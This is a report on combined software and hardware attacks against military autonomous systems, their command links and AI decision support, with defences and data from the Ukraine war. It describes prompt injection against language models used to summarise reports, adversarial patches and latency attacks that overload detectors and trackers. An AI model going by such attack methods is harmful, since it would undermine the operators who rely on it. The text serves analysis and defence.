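# Combined software and hardware attacks on military autonomous systems and their command links: how they work and how to defend against them

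## What is there to attack in a military autonomous system, and why combine software with hardware attacks?

Uncrewed systems are air, land or sea vehicles with nobody aboard. A remote operator, the vehicle's own software, or both steer them. Armed forces use them for surveillance, supply and strikes, and they rarely operate alone. A command link (a radio, satellite or cable connection) carries orders to the vehicle and data back from it. The link connects the vehicle to command and control (C2), the people, software and networks through which commanders see the situation and give orders. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence at each of these points. It identifies objects in camera images, keeps vehicles on course, and powers decision-support systems, which sort data and propose options or targets to a human who decides.

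An opponent can attack this arrangement by kinetic means, which destroy by physical force, or by non-kinetic means, which use code, radio energy or deception. A combined attack uses both against the same system, so that the damage from one makes the other more effective. How well that works depends on how the system's parts rely on one another, which is easiest to see by following one piece of information through the system.

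### One detection, one order

A reconnaissance drone that films a truck and is then ordered to keep following it needs equipment both in the air and on the ground. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, list the parts of a civilian off-the-shelf drone system: a flight controller with its processor, operating system and firmware (the low-level code that runs the hardware), sensors, motors, and a ground station connected by radio. A military aircraft has more expensive parts that do broadly the same jobs. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), who screened some 25,000 articles for *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, add the cloud servers behind the ground station. They warn that a failure in one component harms the others and can make the whole system fail.

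Besides the camera, the sensors include gyroscopes, which measure how the aircraft is rotating. Sound can disrupt them. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of resilience in machines that couple software to physical motion, describes an experiment in which a tone made a gyroscope's tiny mechanical parts vibrate and produced false rotation readings. These readings passed through the software that estimates the drone's attitude to the controller, and the drone became unstable. An attacker who replaces a sensor's firmware can do similar harm by controlling what the sensor reports.

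Next, the onboard model, a program trained on labelled pictures, classifies the shape on the road as a truck. Its characteristic software failure comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that an AI model misreads them. A few painted patches on the truck's roof might mean nothing to a human observer but lead the model to classify it as a shed. Shrestha and colleagues note that subtle changes of this sort could leave a drone dodging obstacles that do not exist. Because the paint is physical and the failure is in software, the line between hardware and software attacks is already a little blurred. The model can also fail because its processor overheats, loses power, or contains a part that somebody tampered with before delivery.

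A detection is of little use unless the drone knows where it is. Many drones take their position from satellites and fill the gaps with inertial sensors, which add up the aircraft's own movements. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver loses it, and a broken antenna has the same effect. Spoofing sends a false signal or message that the receiver accepts as true, such as a counterfeit satellite signal that makes the drone calculate its position as three kilometres east of where it really is. Shrestha and colleagues also list software attacks on the databases that hold flight paths and no-fly zones. After such an attack, a drone may navigate accurately but follow a route that the attacker has changed.

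The picture and its coordinates now go down the command link, which can be broken by a jammer, a shell that hits a relay mast, or malicious code. FDD (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites two Russian cyberattacks. The first hit Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network hours before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the second destroyed core systems at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telecom operator, in December 2023.

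An operator at the ground station sees the truck on a screen, and malicious software has infected such stations before. In 2011 a virus got into the systems behind American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base and recorded pilots' keystrokes during missions. According to Shrestha and colleagues, it crossed between public and classified networks on removable drives and survived repeated attempts to remove it. An aircraft can also physically damage its own station. In 2012 an S-100 drone on a test flight in South Korea crashed into its control vehicle, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military reportedly looked into whether North Korean interference with satellite navigation had caused the crash.

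The operator passes the detection to the C2 software, where a decision-support system compares it with other reports and proposes what to do. A fire in the server room would stop this work, and so would saturation, which means presenting a defence with more objects, data or decisions than it can handle in time. If an air-defence battery can engage ten objects in a minute and thirty arrive in the same minute, twenty get through, however good its software is. Staff can also be saturated if they receive more alerts than they can read.

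Prompt injection is a software failure specific to language models, which some staffs may use to summarise reports. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, and the model follows them as if they were orders. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve him for interview. The same attack can work on a tool that summarises field reports, and the instructions can also be text on a physical sign in front of a camera.

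All of this depends on data centres, which need electricity and cooling. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Kunertova (2026) identifies both as points where sabotage could cause outages. She also says attackers could use software to manipulate cloud systems that rely on commercial technology.

The commander decides, and the order to keep following the truck travels back along the same path, so most of the chain has to work twice, and on time. Bulusu treats delay as seriously as false data. A controller that is provably stable at one sampling rate can become unstable when an overrunning software task slows it down, even if every value it receives is correct.

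### With a link and without one

How much these failures matter depends on who controls the vehicle. Under remote control, a person flies it from moment to moment, so a broken command link affects it immediately. Under supervised autonomy, the vehicle flies and navigates by itself while a person approves its important actions or stands ready to stop them. A short break in the link may then do no harm, but a long one triggers the vehicle's programmed lost-link behaviour, such as circling, returning home or landing. When the vehicle operates without a link, its onboard software completes the task.

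Many drones move between these modes in a single flight. Kunertova describes aircraft that fly parts of a mission on autopilot and leave the final decision to engage to a human. A drone with no command link can still depend on satellite positioning, which can be jammed, so her claim that jamming works against autonomous platforms only when they communicate among themselves is too strong if taken literally. The alternative she describes, in which a downward-facing camera compares the ground with stored satellite images, exists because of that dependence. Removing the command link removes one target, but it makes the sensors and the onboard model more critical, because no person is there to notice that the model has confused a shed with a truck or to call the vehicle back.

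### Data, algorithms and computing power

Kunertova instead sorts the targets by what AI needs to function, using the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power. Data are what sensors and other sources collect. Algorithms are the instructions that process the data, including a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Computing power covers chips, servers, electricity and cooling. An opponent can attack each by cyber, physical or electromagnetic means, and her examples sort roughly as follows.

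| | Cyber | Physical | Electromagnetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoned or mislabelled training sets | Damage to undersea cables or satellites | Blinded or spoofed sensors |
| Algorithms | Theft or alteration of model weights | Espionage inside suppliers' laboratories | False signals that push a model into wrong conclusions |
| Computing power | Manipulated cloud systems | Loss of electricity or cooling | Microwave weapons against electronics |

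The row for algorithms has the least in it because an attacker can't strike an algorithm physically and has to reach it through the people who build it, the data that feed it or the machine that runs it. An attack can also start in one row and affect another. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of camera-based driving systems, lists data, models and inputs as the three surfaces open to attack, and gives data poisoning as the example of an attack that enters through one surface and then alters another. The survey lists live sensor input separately, while Kunertova counts it as data. Her scheme can include the power cable, which has no obvious place in the survey's. A defender who used only one of these lists would have a gap.

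The experts Kunertova consulted thought the most likely hostile actions were blinding reconnaissance sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, damaging undersea cables and spying in suppliers' laboratories. They ranked people as the weakest point, followed by data and algorithms, then computing power. People, they said, fall for phishing, trust the machine too much and lose skills they don't use. The ranking comes from interviews and a closed workshop that NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist helped to set up, so it reflects informed opinion rather than a count of incidents.

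### Does AI add a new kind of weakness?

Kunertova argues that attacks on military AI resemble those that armed forces already know from cyberspace, in which somebody steals files, corrupts data or cuts the power. In this view, disciplined security and a resilient electricity supply keep the danger manageable. But the consequences grow once commanders rely on AI to see, decide and act. Interference that used to be a nuisance in an office network can then make them lose their picture of the battle in the middle of a crisis.

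Prompt injection is the obvious test case, and David C would probably not accept the claim as it stands. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database cannot treat the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He therefore thinks that there may never be a complete cure for prompt injection, and that organisations that cannot accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task.

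Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove this formally. Suppose a detector classifies a model's internal values as coming from either trusted instructions or untrusted content, and both are equally common. The lowest error rate any detector can reach is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of values and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector still errs 5% of the time.

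The formula is a textbook result, and the argument depends on the overlap. The overlap exists for single tokens, since the word "the" enters the model as the same string of numbers whether it appears in an order or an enemy leaflet. For the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, citing published attacks that succeeded. They add that finite training cannot certify a model against endless ways of encoding the same message. This rules out a guarantee but not good performance. The theorem does not cover designs in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow.

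The same paper gives Kunertova some support, because it likens prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a decades-old flaw in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code. The weakness therefore has a familiar cause, but it doesn't have a familiar remedy, at least not yet, and the remedy matters more to somebody who has to protect a C2 system. Patching will not fix it. David C recommends limiting what the model's output can set in motion, for instance by giving a model no more authority than the people whose text it is processing. A model that reads enemy radio traffic would then have no power to issue orders. Much of the hardware in the earlier example is not open to prompt injection, since an image classifier and an autopilot have no prompt.

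### When the fallback goes too

Designers expect parts to fail and give many of them a backup. Inertial sensors can guide a drone for a while when satellite navigation drops out, a generator starts when the mains fail, and officers can talk by radio when C2 software freezes. Good backups produce graceful degradation, in which a force loses capability step by step as parts fail instead of all at once. In Bulusu's terms, a fault is a deviation in a signal, an error is the wrong estimate that follows from it, and a failure occurs when the error breaks a safety or mission limit. A good backup takes over before a fault or error leads to a failure.

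Every fallback in an autonomous system assumes that something else still works. A drone that loses its command link may use satellite navigation to return home, which works if only the link is jammed. If its satellite position is also false, the drone follows its safety routine correctly but arrives in the wrong place. Shrestha and colleagues describe the capture of an American RQ-170 Sentinel in similar terms, with jamming and false satellite positions together forcing it down. That account goes back to Iranian claims that American officials disputed, so it is more useful as an illustration of a combined attack than as evidence that one happened.

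Combined attacks are harder to defend against because protection against one kind of attack often does nothing against another. Bulusu gives the examples of a monitor that checks whether a program is running as written, and so misses false sensor readings, and a controller that tolerates noise but not delay. Similarly, a generator protects a data centre against a power cut but not against corrupted software on the servers.

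A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several safeguards designed to be independent. The main and backup radios may lose power when a shared generator stops, or two C2 servers in different cities may install the same faulty update. Such failures can happen by accident, but an enemy can also cause them, for example by tampering with a component used in both the main system and its spare. A combined attack achieves the same result with two events timed to coincide. Engineers justify a spare by multiplying failure rates together, since accidents seldom disable a system and its spare in the same hour. Those rates are a poor guide to deliberate attack because an opponent can choose the timing.

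Combined attacks are still difficult. Kunertova points out that cyber operations need intelligence in advance and that their effects are hard to judge as they happen, while electronic warfare is limited by range and power. An attacker who needs both within the same few minutes faces all of these difficulties and must also coordinate the timing. This is demanding if the target's fallbacks are independent, but one attack may be enough if they have an unnoticed dependence on the same generator, supplier or piece of software. Kunertova therefore wants NATO to map cyber and physical dependencies together and look for single points of failure.

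Testers who check each safeguard separately can find that each one works and still miss cases where two fail together. *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a US Department of Defense manual that took effect that December, incorporated and cancelled older memoranda that had covered cyber assessments, electromagnetic effects and cloud systems separately.

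## How can an AI-enabled defence be overwhelmed?

An air defence is overwhelmed when it runs short of any one of four things: interceptors (the missiles, shells or small drones it fires at incoming targets), channels (the number of targets it can track and engage at once), computing time, or its operators' attention. A battery with full magazines and free launchers still fails if the officer who approves each shot cannot keep up, and spending more on the other three would not help.

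### A battery with four channels

In a hypothetical example, a battery has four channels that each need 30 seconds to engage a target, so it can engage 8 targets a minute. If 12 arrive every minute and the excess targets cross the battery's range before a channel is free, 4 a minute go unengaged for as long as the raid lasts.

Slower targets give the battery time to work through a queue. If each target stays within reach for three minutes and the queue grows by four a minute, the battery can engage all 60 targets that arrive in the first five minutes of the raid, but it starts to miss some after that. If the targets flew twice as fast and stayed within reach for only 90 seconds, the misses would begin after two minutes.

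If 4 of the 12 are decoys, cheap drones that look like armed ones on radar, a battery that cannot tell them apart uses a third of its shots on decoys and leaves between two and three armed drones a minute unengaged. With perfect sorting, its 8 engagements would cover all 8 armed drones, and the raid would fail. Real sorting makes mistakes, and if the software labels one armed drone in eight as a decoy, one a minute gets through without being fired at.

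Two more channels would also solve the problem, since six can engage 12 targets a minute, but they would empty the magazine faster. Sixty interceptors last seven and a half minutes at 8 targets a minute and five minutes at 12. With 240 cheaper interceptors, the battery could fire for half an hour, but it would still engage only 8 targets a minute unless the cheaper weapon came with its own sensors and crews. These figures assume that every shot hits. If one in five misses, a battery engaging 8 targets a minute destroys 6.4 of them and needs time for second shots.

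Slow software reduces a defence's capacity, just as losing channels does. If an overloaded computer adds ten seconds to each engagement, the four channels handle 6 targets a minute and misses rise from 4 to 6. An attacker who can cause that delay during a raid gets the same kind of benefit as from sending more drones.

### Russia's raids on Ukraine

Russia launched 13,300 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2024 and more than four times as many in 2025, according to figures that Unmanned Airspace quotes from the *Ukraine Air War Monitor*, a monthly analysis by the data analyst Marcus Welsch. The share that Ukraine intercepted fell from 98% in February 2025 to 80% in October, which may reflect saturation. In March 2026, however, Ukraine intercepted 90%, even though Russia launched 6,462 drones that month, a record at the time according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation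 that co-publishes the Monitor. The table gives monthly averages for 2026 from Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV*, from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) and from Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*.

| Share intercepted, 2026 | Long-range drones | Cruise missiles | Ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 83% | 62% | 40% |
| February | 87% | 64% | 30% |
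| April | 89% | 89% | 17% |
| May | 91.5% | 78% | 26% |
| June | 90.1% | 79% | 41% |

Larger raids did not lower the share of drones stopped. It never fell below 89% on four February nights with around 400 drones each, and it was between 93% and 96% in the big attacks of June and early July, which each used more than 600. This is probably because the large raids were aimed mainly at Kyiv, where Ukraine has concentrated its defences, while smaller attacks were spread across regions. Comparing large and small raids therefore partly means comparing well and poorly defended places. The figures don't prove that larger numbers never weaken a defence, but they do show that the Ukrainian system could handle several hundred slow drones a night.

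Speed has mattered more. Russia has since switched much of its production to jet-powered versions of the Shahed, its main attack drone. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) reports the General Staff's count that defenders downed 89% of conventional Shaheds and 66% of the jets that month. In the week of 22 to 28 November, jets made up nearly 60% of launches. Defenders stopped 871 of 1,126 jets, or 77.4%, and 91% of everything else, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. About 255 jets got through, compared with roughly 70 drones of all other types. A faster drone spends less time within reach, as in the example above, and also outruns some of the weapons that work against a slow one.

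Ballistic missiles can overwhelm a defence by using up its interceptors. Ukraine stops them mainly with Patriot, an American system whose interceptors are scarce, and crews generally fire two at each missile. Welsch cites an estimate that European NATO states can obtain at best 400 to 500 Patriot interceptors a year plus 100 of the Franco-Italian Aster-30, enough for about 300 ballistic missiles. Russia builds roughly 960 ballistic and similar missiles a year. Ukraine intercepted 44% of the ballistic missiles in the raid of 15 June 2026, 17% on 2 July and none on 6 July, which Welsch reads as a sign that interceptors were running low. The same defenders stopped 95% to 100% of cruise missiles on those nights, which fits his reading.

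The Konrad Adenauer Foundation links the fall to 17% in April to heavy use of Patriot interceptors in the war between the United States and Iran, which drew on the same stocks. This is evidence about supply and does not show how many Iranian drones and missiles reached their targets in the Gulf.

### Who counts, and what they count

Nearly all these figures come from the Ukrainian armed forces' counts of their own successes. Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) reports that Russia launched 982 drones and missiles in a single day in March and that Kyiv claimed to have neutralised 931, but adds the caution "if the numbers are accurate". Ukraine has a motive to overstate its interception rate for drones, to raise morale, and perhaps one to understate its rate for ballistic missiles, since it is asking allies for interceptors.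 The ballistic figures were already low before the present shortage, though. Kyiv Post (2026) puts the rate at about a third for a 30-day period in August and September 2025.

Decoys make the headline rate hard to interpret. In December 2025 they were 38% of the drones, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. For February 2026 Welsch counts 63% as Shaheds and most of the rest as Gerberas, a cheap type that Russia uses largely as a decoy. The March edition counts Shaheds and Gerberas together as 63% and the rest as decoys, so the shares for the two months are not comparable. If all 658 drones that got through in February were armed, Ukraine stopped about 79% of the armed drones, compared with a headline rate of 87%. Some decoys will have got through too, so the true figure lies between the two.

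The military's own tallies also differ. For October 2026, the General Staff reports 4,859 Shaheds of all types downed out of 6,473 launched, or 75%. The Air Force's total of 7,143 drones destroyed that month, reported in UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026), is higher because it includes Gerberas and another decoy, the Parody. Comparing June's 90% with October's 75% would overstate the decline, because the October rate excludes decoys.

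### Making the computer work too hard

A raid fills a defence's computers with real objects, but researchers have shown that they can also be filled with objects that do not exist. A typical camera-based detector proposes several overlapping boxes around each object and then removes the duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS compares boxes in pairs, so 100 boxes can need 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 boxes about 50 million. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) presents a faint pattern that produces many "phantom" boxes when laid over any picture. The pattern leaves the real detections largely intact, unlike most adversarial examples, which usually aim to cause errors, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may miss the delay.

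*Overload* (2023) timed the duplicate-removal step on an NVIDIA Jetson NX, a small computer of the kind that robots and drones carry. A survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), reports that *Overload* can raise the processing time for an image to as much as ten times normal. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a faster chip only partly solves the problem. Small computers run out of processing power, while desktop machines lose time moving data between the graphics chip and the main processor.

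*Latency NMS Attacks*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, tested four published latency attacks under realistic conditions and concluded that in their current form they are "just fantasy". The attacks did not carry over from one model to another, so an attacker would have to know exactly which detector the target runs. Gu and colleagues think this conclusion goes a little too far. The testers measured how long the duplicate-removal step takes for a given number of boxes and compared that with the time applications allow, rather than timing every attack on every machine. On an ordinary processor without a graphics chip, an older detector could still fall two seconds behind.

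Newer detectors skip the duplicate-removal step, but the tracker, the software that decides whether a truck in this frame is the same truck as in the last one, can still be overloaded. It compares every known track with every new detection, and a phantom that appears once can stay on its list for many frames. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked such systems on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful computer than the NX. A pattern too faint to see increased total processing time by 9% to 47% with a common tracker, which missed no deadlines. With a pattern four times as strong, another tracker took more than 13 times as long and missed every deadline.

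Older detectors with trackers attached did worse. On the same type of computer, an attack called SlowTrack raised the number of tracks from about 20 to almost 1,700 and the tracking time from 3 to 140 milliseconds. *TrackShield* (2026), which used SlowTrack to test a defence, did not limit how visibly the attack could alter the picture. The tracker's accuracy score also fell from 57 to 1, so an operator would probably have noticed something was wrong.

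How much a slow stage matters depends on the rest of the system, and Gu and colleagues' survey gives a formula for it. Let a frame normally take time T, let the attacked stage account for a share f of it, and let the attack make that stage A times slower. The whole frame then takes T × (1 + f(A − 1)). The system misses its deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

Suppose a system has 50 milliseconds to process a frame and normally needs 25. If the attacked stage accounts for 5% of the processing time, the attacker must make it take more than 21 times as long for the system to miss its deadline. If the stage accounts for half of the time, it must take more than three times as long. A slowdown of several hundred times in one component can therefore have a far smaller effect on the whole system. SlowTrack reports average slowdowns of 454 times for the tracking stage and 28 times for the whole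 camera system.

Most of these experiments concern cars, and few left the laboratory. Some teams projected patterns into a real scene and measured delays of seconds, but the collisions happened in simulators. One group slowed a real test vehicle's perception to more than three seconds a frame by sending it false messages in the format vehicles use to share what they see. The survey's comparison includes no full road test. Air defences also find most of their targets by radar, so the closest military parallel is probably an interceptor drone that steers by camera and has a small onboard computer.

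The defences that researchers have tested since late 2024 work better than the attacks' reputation would suggest, and each has a price.

| Defence | Source | Result | Price or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the detector on attacked pictures | Wang and colleagues | 13 to 43 frames a second under attack, on a Jetson Orin NX | Some accuracy lost on normal pictures |
| Clean the picture before detection | *Latency NMS Attacks* | Number of boxes back to normal for all four attacks | Not tried on an attacker who prepares for it |
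| Cap the detections passed to the tracker | Gu and colleagues, *TrackFlood* | Slowdown cut to between 1% and 3% | With one detector, only 42% of real detections got in |
| Cap the work inside the tracker | *TrackShield* | Missed deadlines down from 100% to 0.7% | Tracking accuracy stayed poor under attack |

The second row has no opponent who adapts to the defence, a weakness shared by the whole field. In a related setting, where a small device passes hard pictures to a remote server, attackers defeated all twelve kinds of picture-cleaning they adapted to. A cap is sturdier because it does not have to recognise an attack, but it has to come before the slow step. One popular setting limits how many objects leave the duplicate-removal step, but by then the computer has already compared them. Even a well-placed cap protects only its own stage. In one *TrackShield* test, the software that recognises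 objects by their appearance ran before the cap and took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds that the tracking stage needed under attack.

### More than the staff can read

If one officer must approve each of the battery's engagements and takes ten seconds to do it, the battery is limited to 6 engagements a minute, although its channels can manage 8. Adding launchers would not raise that limit. Under fire, the officer is likely to speed up by looking less carefully, and an approval made in two seconds is hardly a check.

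An opponent can create this pressure without launching anything, by feeding a decision-support system false radar contacts, invented radio traffic or old photographs with new dates. Kunertova warns that flooding such systems with noisy data, or with data in which the software can find no pattern, adds to commanders' uncertainty when they are already short of time.

A second invented example shows how this works even if the software is sound. A system screens 1,000 reports an hour, of which 10 describe a real threat. It flags 90% of the real ones and, by mistake, 2% of the others. That gives 9 true flags and about 20 false ones, and the staff, who can read 30 an hour, see them all. The opponent then adds 4,000 worthless reports an hour. The software is as accurate as before, but it now produces 9 true flags and about 100 false ones. If the staff read 30 of these in no particular order, they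 will see two or three of the real threats on average.

If the system uses a language model, a single document may be enough to use up its computing time. Models that reason at length before they answer can spend tens of thousands of tokens on one innocent-looking request, according to Gu and colleagues' survey, and the text that triggers this can be in a file the system retrieves. One such attack got past the detectors its designers tested in more than 98% of attempts. A fixed limit on answer length stops this attack, but it also cuts off legitimate work on hard questions.

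There is much less evidence on how people are overwhelmed than on how chips are. Kunertova's interviews and workshop support the general worry but cannot establish how many alerts an hour are too many. She adds that as these systems grow more complex they also fail by accident, so staff overwhelmed by false alerts may be unable to tell whether an enemy or a software fault is responsible.

### What defenders do about it

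A defence that expects to run short has to decide beforehand what it will let through. In the four-channel example the battery misses 4 targets a minute whatever it does, but the damage depends on whether those 4 are decoys, drones heading for open fields or missiles heading for a power station. Software can rank targets by what they threaten and how soon, which is among the better uses of AI in air defence. The rules also need to prevent waste, such as firing a Patriot interceptor at a drone that a gun could stop. An opponent who works out the rules will send decoys along the routes that rank highest, so the rules need to change from time to time. They also have to account for protecting the air-defence positions themselves. Welsch reports that Russia concentrates its waves on single points and puts the positions there at risk, and that protecting them leaves other places short of air defence.

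Layers reduce the load on each weapon. If three layers each stop 60% of what reaches them, 6.4% of attackers get through all three, and the last layer faces only 16 of every 100. This holds only if the layers fail independently, which they don't if all three rely on one radar for warning. Ukraine's layers include fighter aircraft, missile batteries, jammers, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones. By February 2026, interceptor drones accounted for about a third of the drones brought down, according to figures Welsch cites. He credits them with much of that winter's recovery. They are cheap enough to build in large numbers and come with their own crews, so they let the defence engage more targets at once as well as adding ammunition.

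In the short essay *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn expects defensive autonomous weapons to be cheaper than offensive ones because they need less mobility. Ukraine's interceptor drones show that defence can be cheap, but his reason hardly applies to them because they have to chase their targets. Defending against ballistic missiles still costs more than attacking with them.

Jamming is not limited by the number of channels, because one transmitter can affect many drones at once. At Kunertova's workshop, participants ranked possible replies to an imagined mass drone attack in the Baltic region by how far each might escalate the conflict. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to kinetic strikes, and also ranked directed-energy weapons, which use lasers or microwaves, below cyber operations. However, jamming does little against a drone that needs neither a command link nor satellite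 navigation.

Directed-energy weapons would ease the shortage of interceptors, since each shot uses electricity instead of a missile. A laser still has a channel limit because it must hold its beam on one target at a time, while a microwave weapon may hit several targets together. Kunertova points out that such weapons make the energy supply the thing to protect, and therefore a target. A manufacturer's film of one drone falling on a clear day is little evidence of how a weapon would handle saturation. A buyer needs independent observers to report how many targets the weapon stopped per minute, including in rain and dust, and how long its power lasted.

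Officers also need a cap on how many contacts they see at once. A screen that shows the ten most urgent contacts, with the rest grouped and available on request, keeps an officer's workload steady however many objects the sensors report. The risk, as in the detector experiments, is that the limit shuts out something real. In the experiment with the remote server, a limit on requests from unidentified senders cut the worst delays for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 0.085 seconds, but it also raised the share of legitimate but unidentified requests that the server refused from 2.8% to 52.1%. A headquarters that adopts such a rule should expect the same effect, and should make sure before a raid that its own units can identify themselves. Kunertova advises keeping a secondary means of passing information and rehearsing with it, which would give reports rejected by the filter another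 way to reach the headquarters.

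## What happens to uncrewed forces when their command link is cut?

In August 2025, two dozen uncrewed boats that the US Navy was testing off the California coast lost contact with their operators and drifted for almost an hour. The cause was a worldwide outage of Starlink, the SpaceX satellite internet service that carried their command link, not an attack. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the episode using internal Navy documents.

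In Navy tests with boats and flying drones that April, Starlink had already struggled to carry the data needed to control several vehicles at once. Officials wrote in a safety report that relying on it had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", and they also faulted radios from one supplier and a network system from another. More dropouts, with no clear cause, followed in the weeks before the August outage.

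This kind of strain on a link shows up only when a force grows. A link that comfortably carries video from six boats will pass a test with three, but adding an eighth boat later may degrade control of all the others.

Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. This is reasonable for accidental outages, since one that lasts an hour will seldom coincide with a battle. The argument is much weaker if somebody can choose when the outage happens, as somebody did in Ukraine six months later.

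### The cut-off of February 2026

SpaceX does not sell Starlink in Russia, but the service works in Ukraine, including the occupied parts, and Russian units used terminals obtained through third countries. Kolomychenko (2026) writes in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?* that by the end of 2025 Russian units were attaching terminals to strike drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of 30 kilometres, but with Starlink, operators steered it onto vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine's jammers did little against these drones, so Kyiv asked SpaceX to switch off the link.

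Accounts of when that happened range from 29 January to 5 February, mainly because SpaceX took more than one step. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying The Economist, dates the company's new rules to 29 January. In a 1 February post quoted by TechSpot (2026), Musk wrote that the steps so far seemed to have worked, and the Institute for the Study of War uses that date. These early steps were probably a speed limit that disconnected any terminal moving faster than 72 or 90 kilometres an hour, depending on the source. That limit disconnects a fast drone but not a terminal in a trench.

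The terminals in Russian trenches failed a few days later. On 2 February the government approved a whitelist of permitted terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026). The first batch covered terminals that users had submitted by the end of 3 February, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification*. The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* reports mass disconnections in the early hours of 5 February, and *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Polish think tank OSW, gives the same date. Many drones had probably lost the link some days before, so comparing drone strikes before and after 5 February would misdate part of the effect.

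### How much did it hurt?

Russian forces certainly lost Starlink service, because their own supporters complained about it. The Moscow Times' *Pro-War Bloggers Report Starlink Outage on Ukrainian Front Line* (2026) counts at least nine bloggers close to the army who reported lost connections. How much damage the outage did is much less certain.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said Russia's entire command-and-control system had collapsed. A Ukrainian drone operator in a BBC report carried by The Star (2026) thought the Russians had lost half of their offensive capacity, though the BBC cautioned that it was early to judge. A General Staff source quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) reported only fewer attacks in some areas.

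Officers at the front disagreed about how losing Starlink affected Russian forces. A marine commander told The Kyiv Independent that assaults had slowed but not stopped. The chief of staff of the Azov Corps saw "nothing noticeable", and another officer had not yet seen the loss prevent an assault. In the same week, according to OSW, Russian forces took the town of Shakhove and gained ground south-east of Sloviansk, which makes a general collapse of command unlikely. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency, because Russian units still had radios and cables behind the lines.

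The best evidence of harm concerns long-range drone strikes. The Institute for the Study of War noticed that after 4 February Rubikon, Russia's leading drone unit, stopped giving detailed locations for its strikes. Rubikon may have been hitting fewer distant targets, or it may have become more careful about what it published. A Ukrainian military spokesman in the south reported fewer strikes by remotely piloted drones and more by glide bombs, so the bombs replaced some of the drone strikes.

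Several other things could have reduced Russian activity that month. Winter weather keeps small drones on the ground, and units regroup between offensives. Ukraine attacked in the Zaporizhzhia region on 8 and 9 February. On 10 February, Russia's internet censor began slowing Telegram, the messaging service Russian troops use for coordination, though the authorities later agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone. Hvylya credits the cut-off with enabling counter-attacks that regained some 400 square kilometres. If that is right, no one can attribute the gain to the lost link or the ground attack alone.

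Most of the witnesses also fight for Ukraine or advise its government. The partisan group Atesh claimed that Russian units that had lost contact with each other killed an assault group of 12 of their own soldiers. Kyiv Post's report relied only on Atesh, so the claim is weak evidence until another source supports it.

Russian forces also found substitutes quickly. By 9 February, according to Beskrestnov, they were delivering terminals for Russia's own older satellites to the front and steering more drones through mesh networks, in which each drone passes the signal on to the next. Some crews went back to ordinary radio, and a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander told The Kyiv Independent that he could intercept their messages. Losing a good link can therefore expose a force as well as slow it down. In November, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn,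 2026) reported Ukrainian intelligence's claim that Russia was already using Rassvet, its new satellite network, for military communications over Ukraine.

The whitelist also disrupted Ukrainian users, because it blocked every terminal that was not on it and registration took up to 48 hours. Civilians had to register at public service centres, where queues formed from early morning. Many of the centres were running on emergency power after Russian strikes on the grid. Beskrestnov acknowledged problems among soldiers who had not submitted their private terminals but, according to OSW, did not consider them serious.

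### The false registration service

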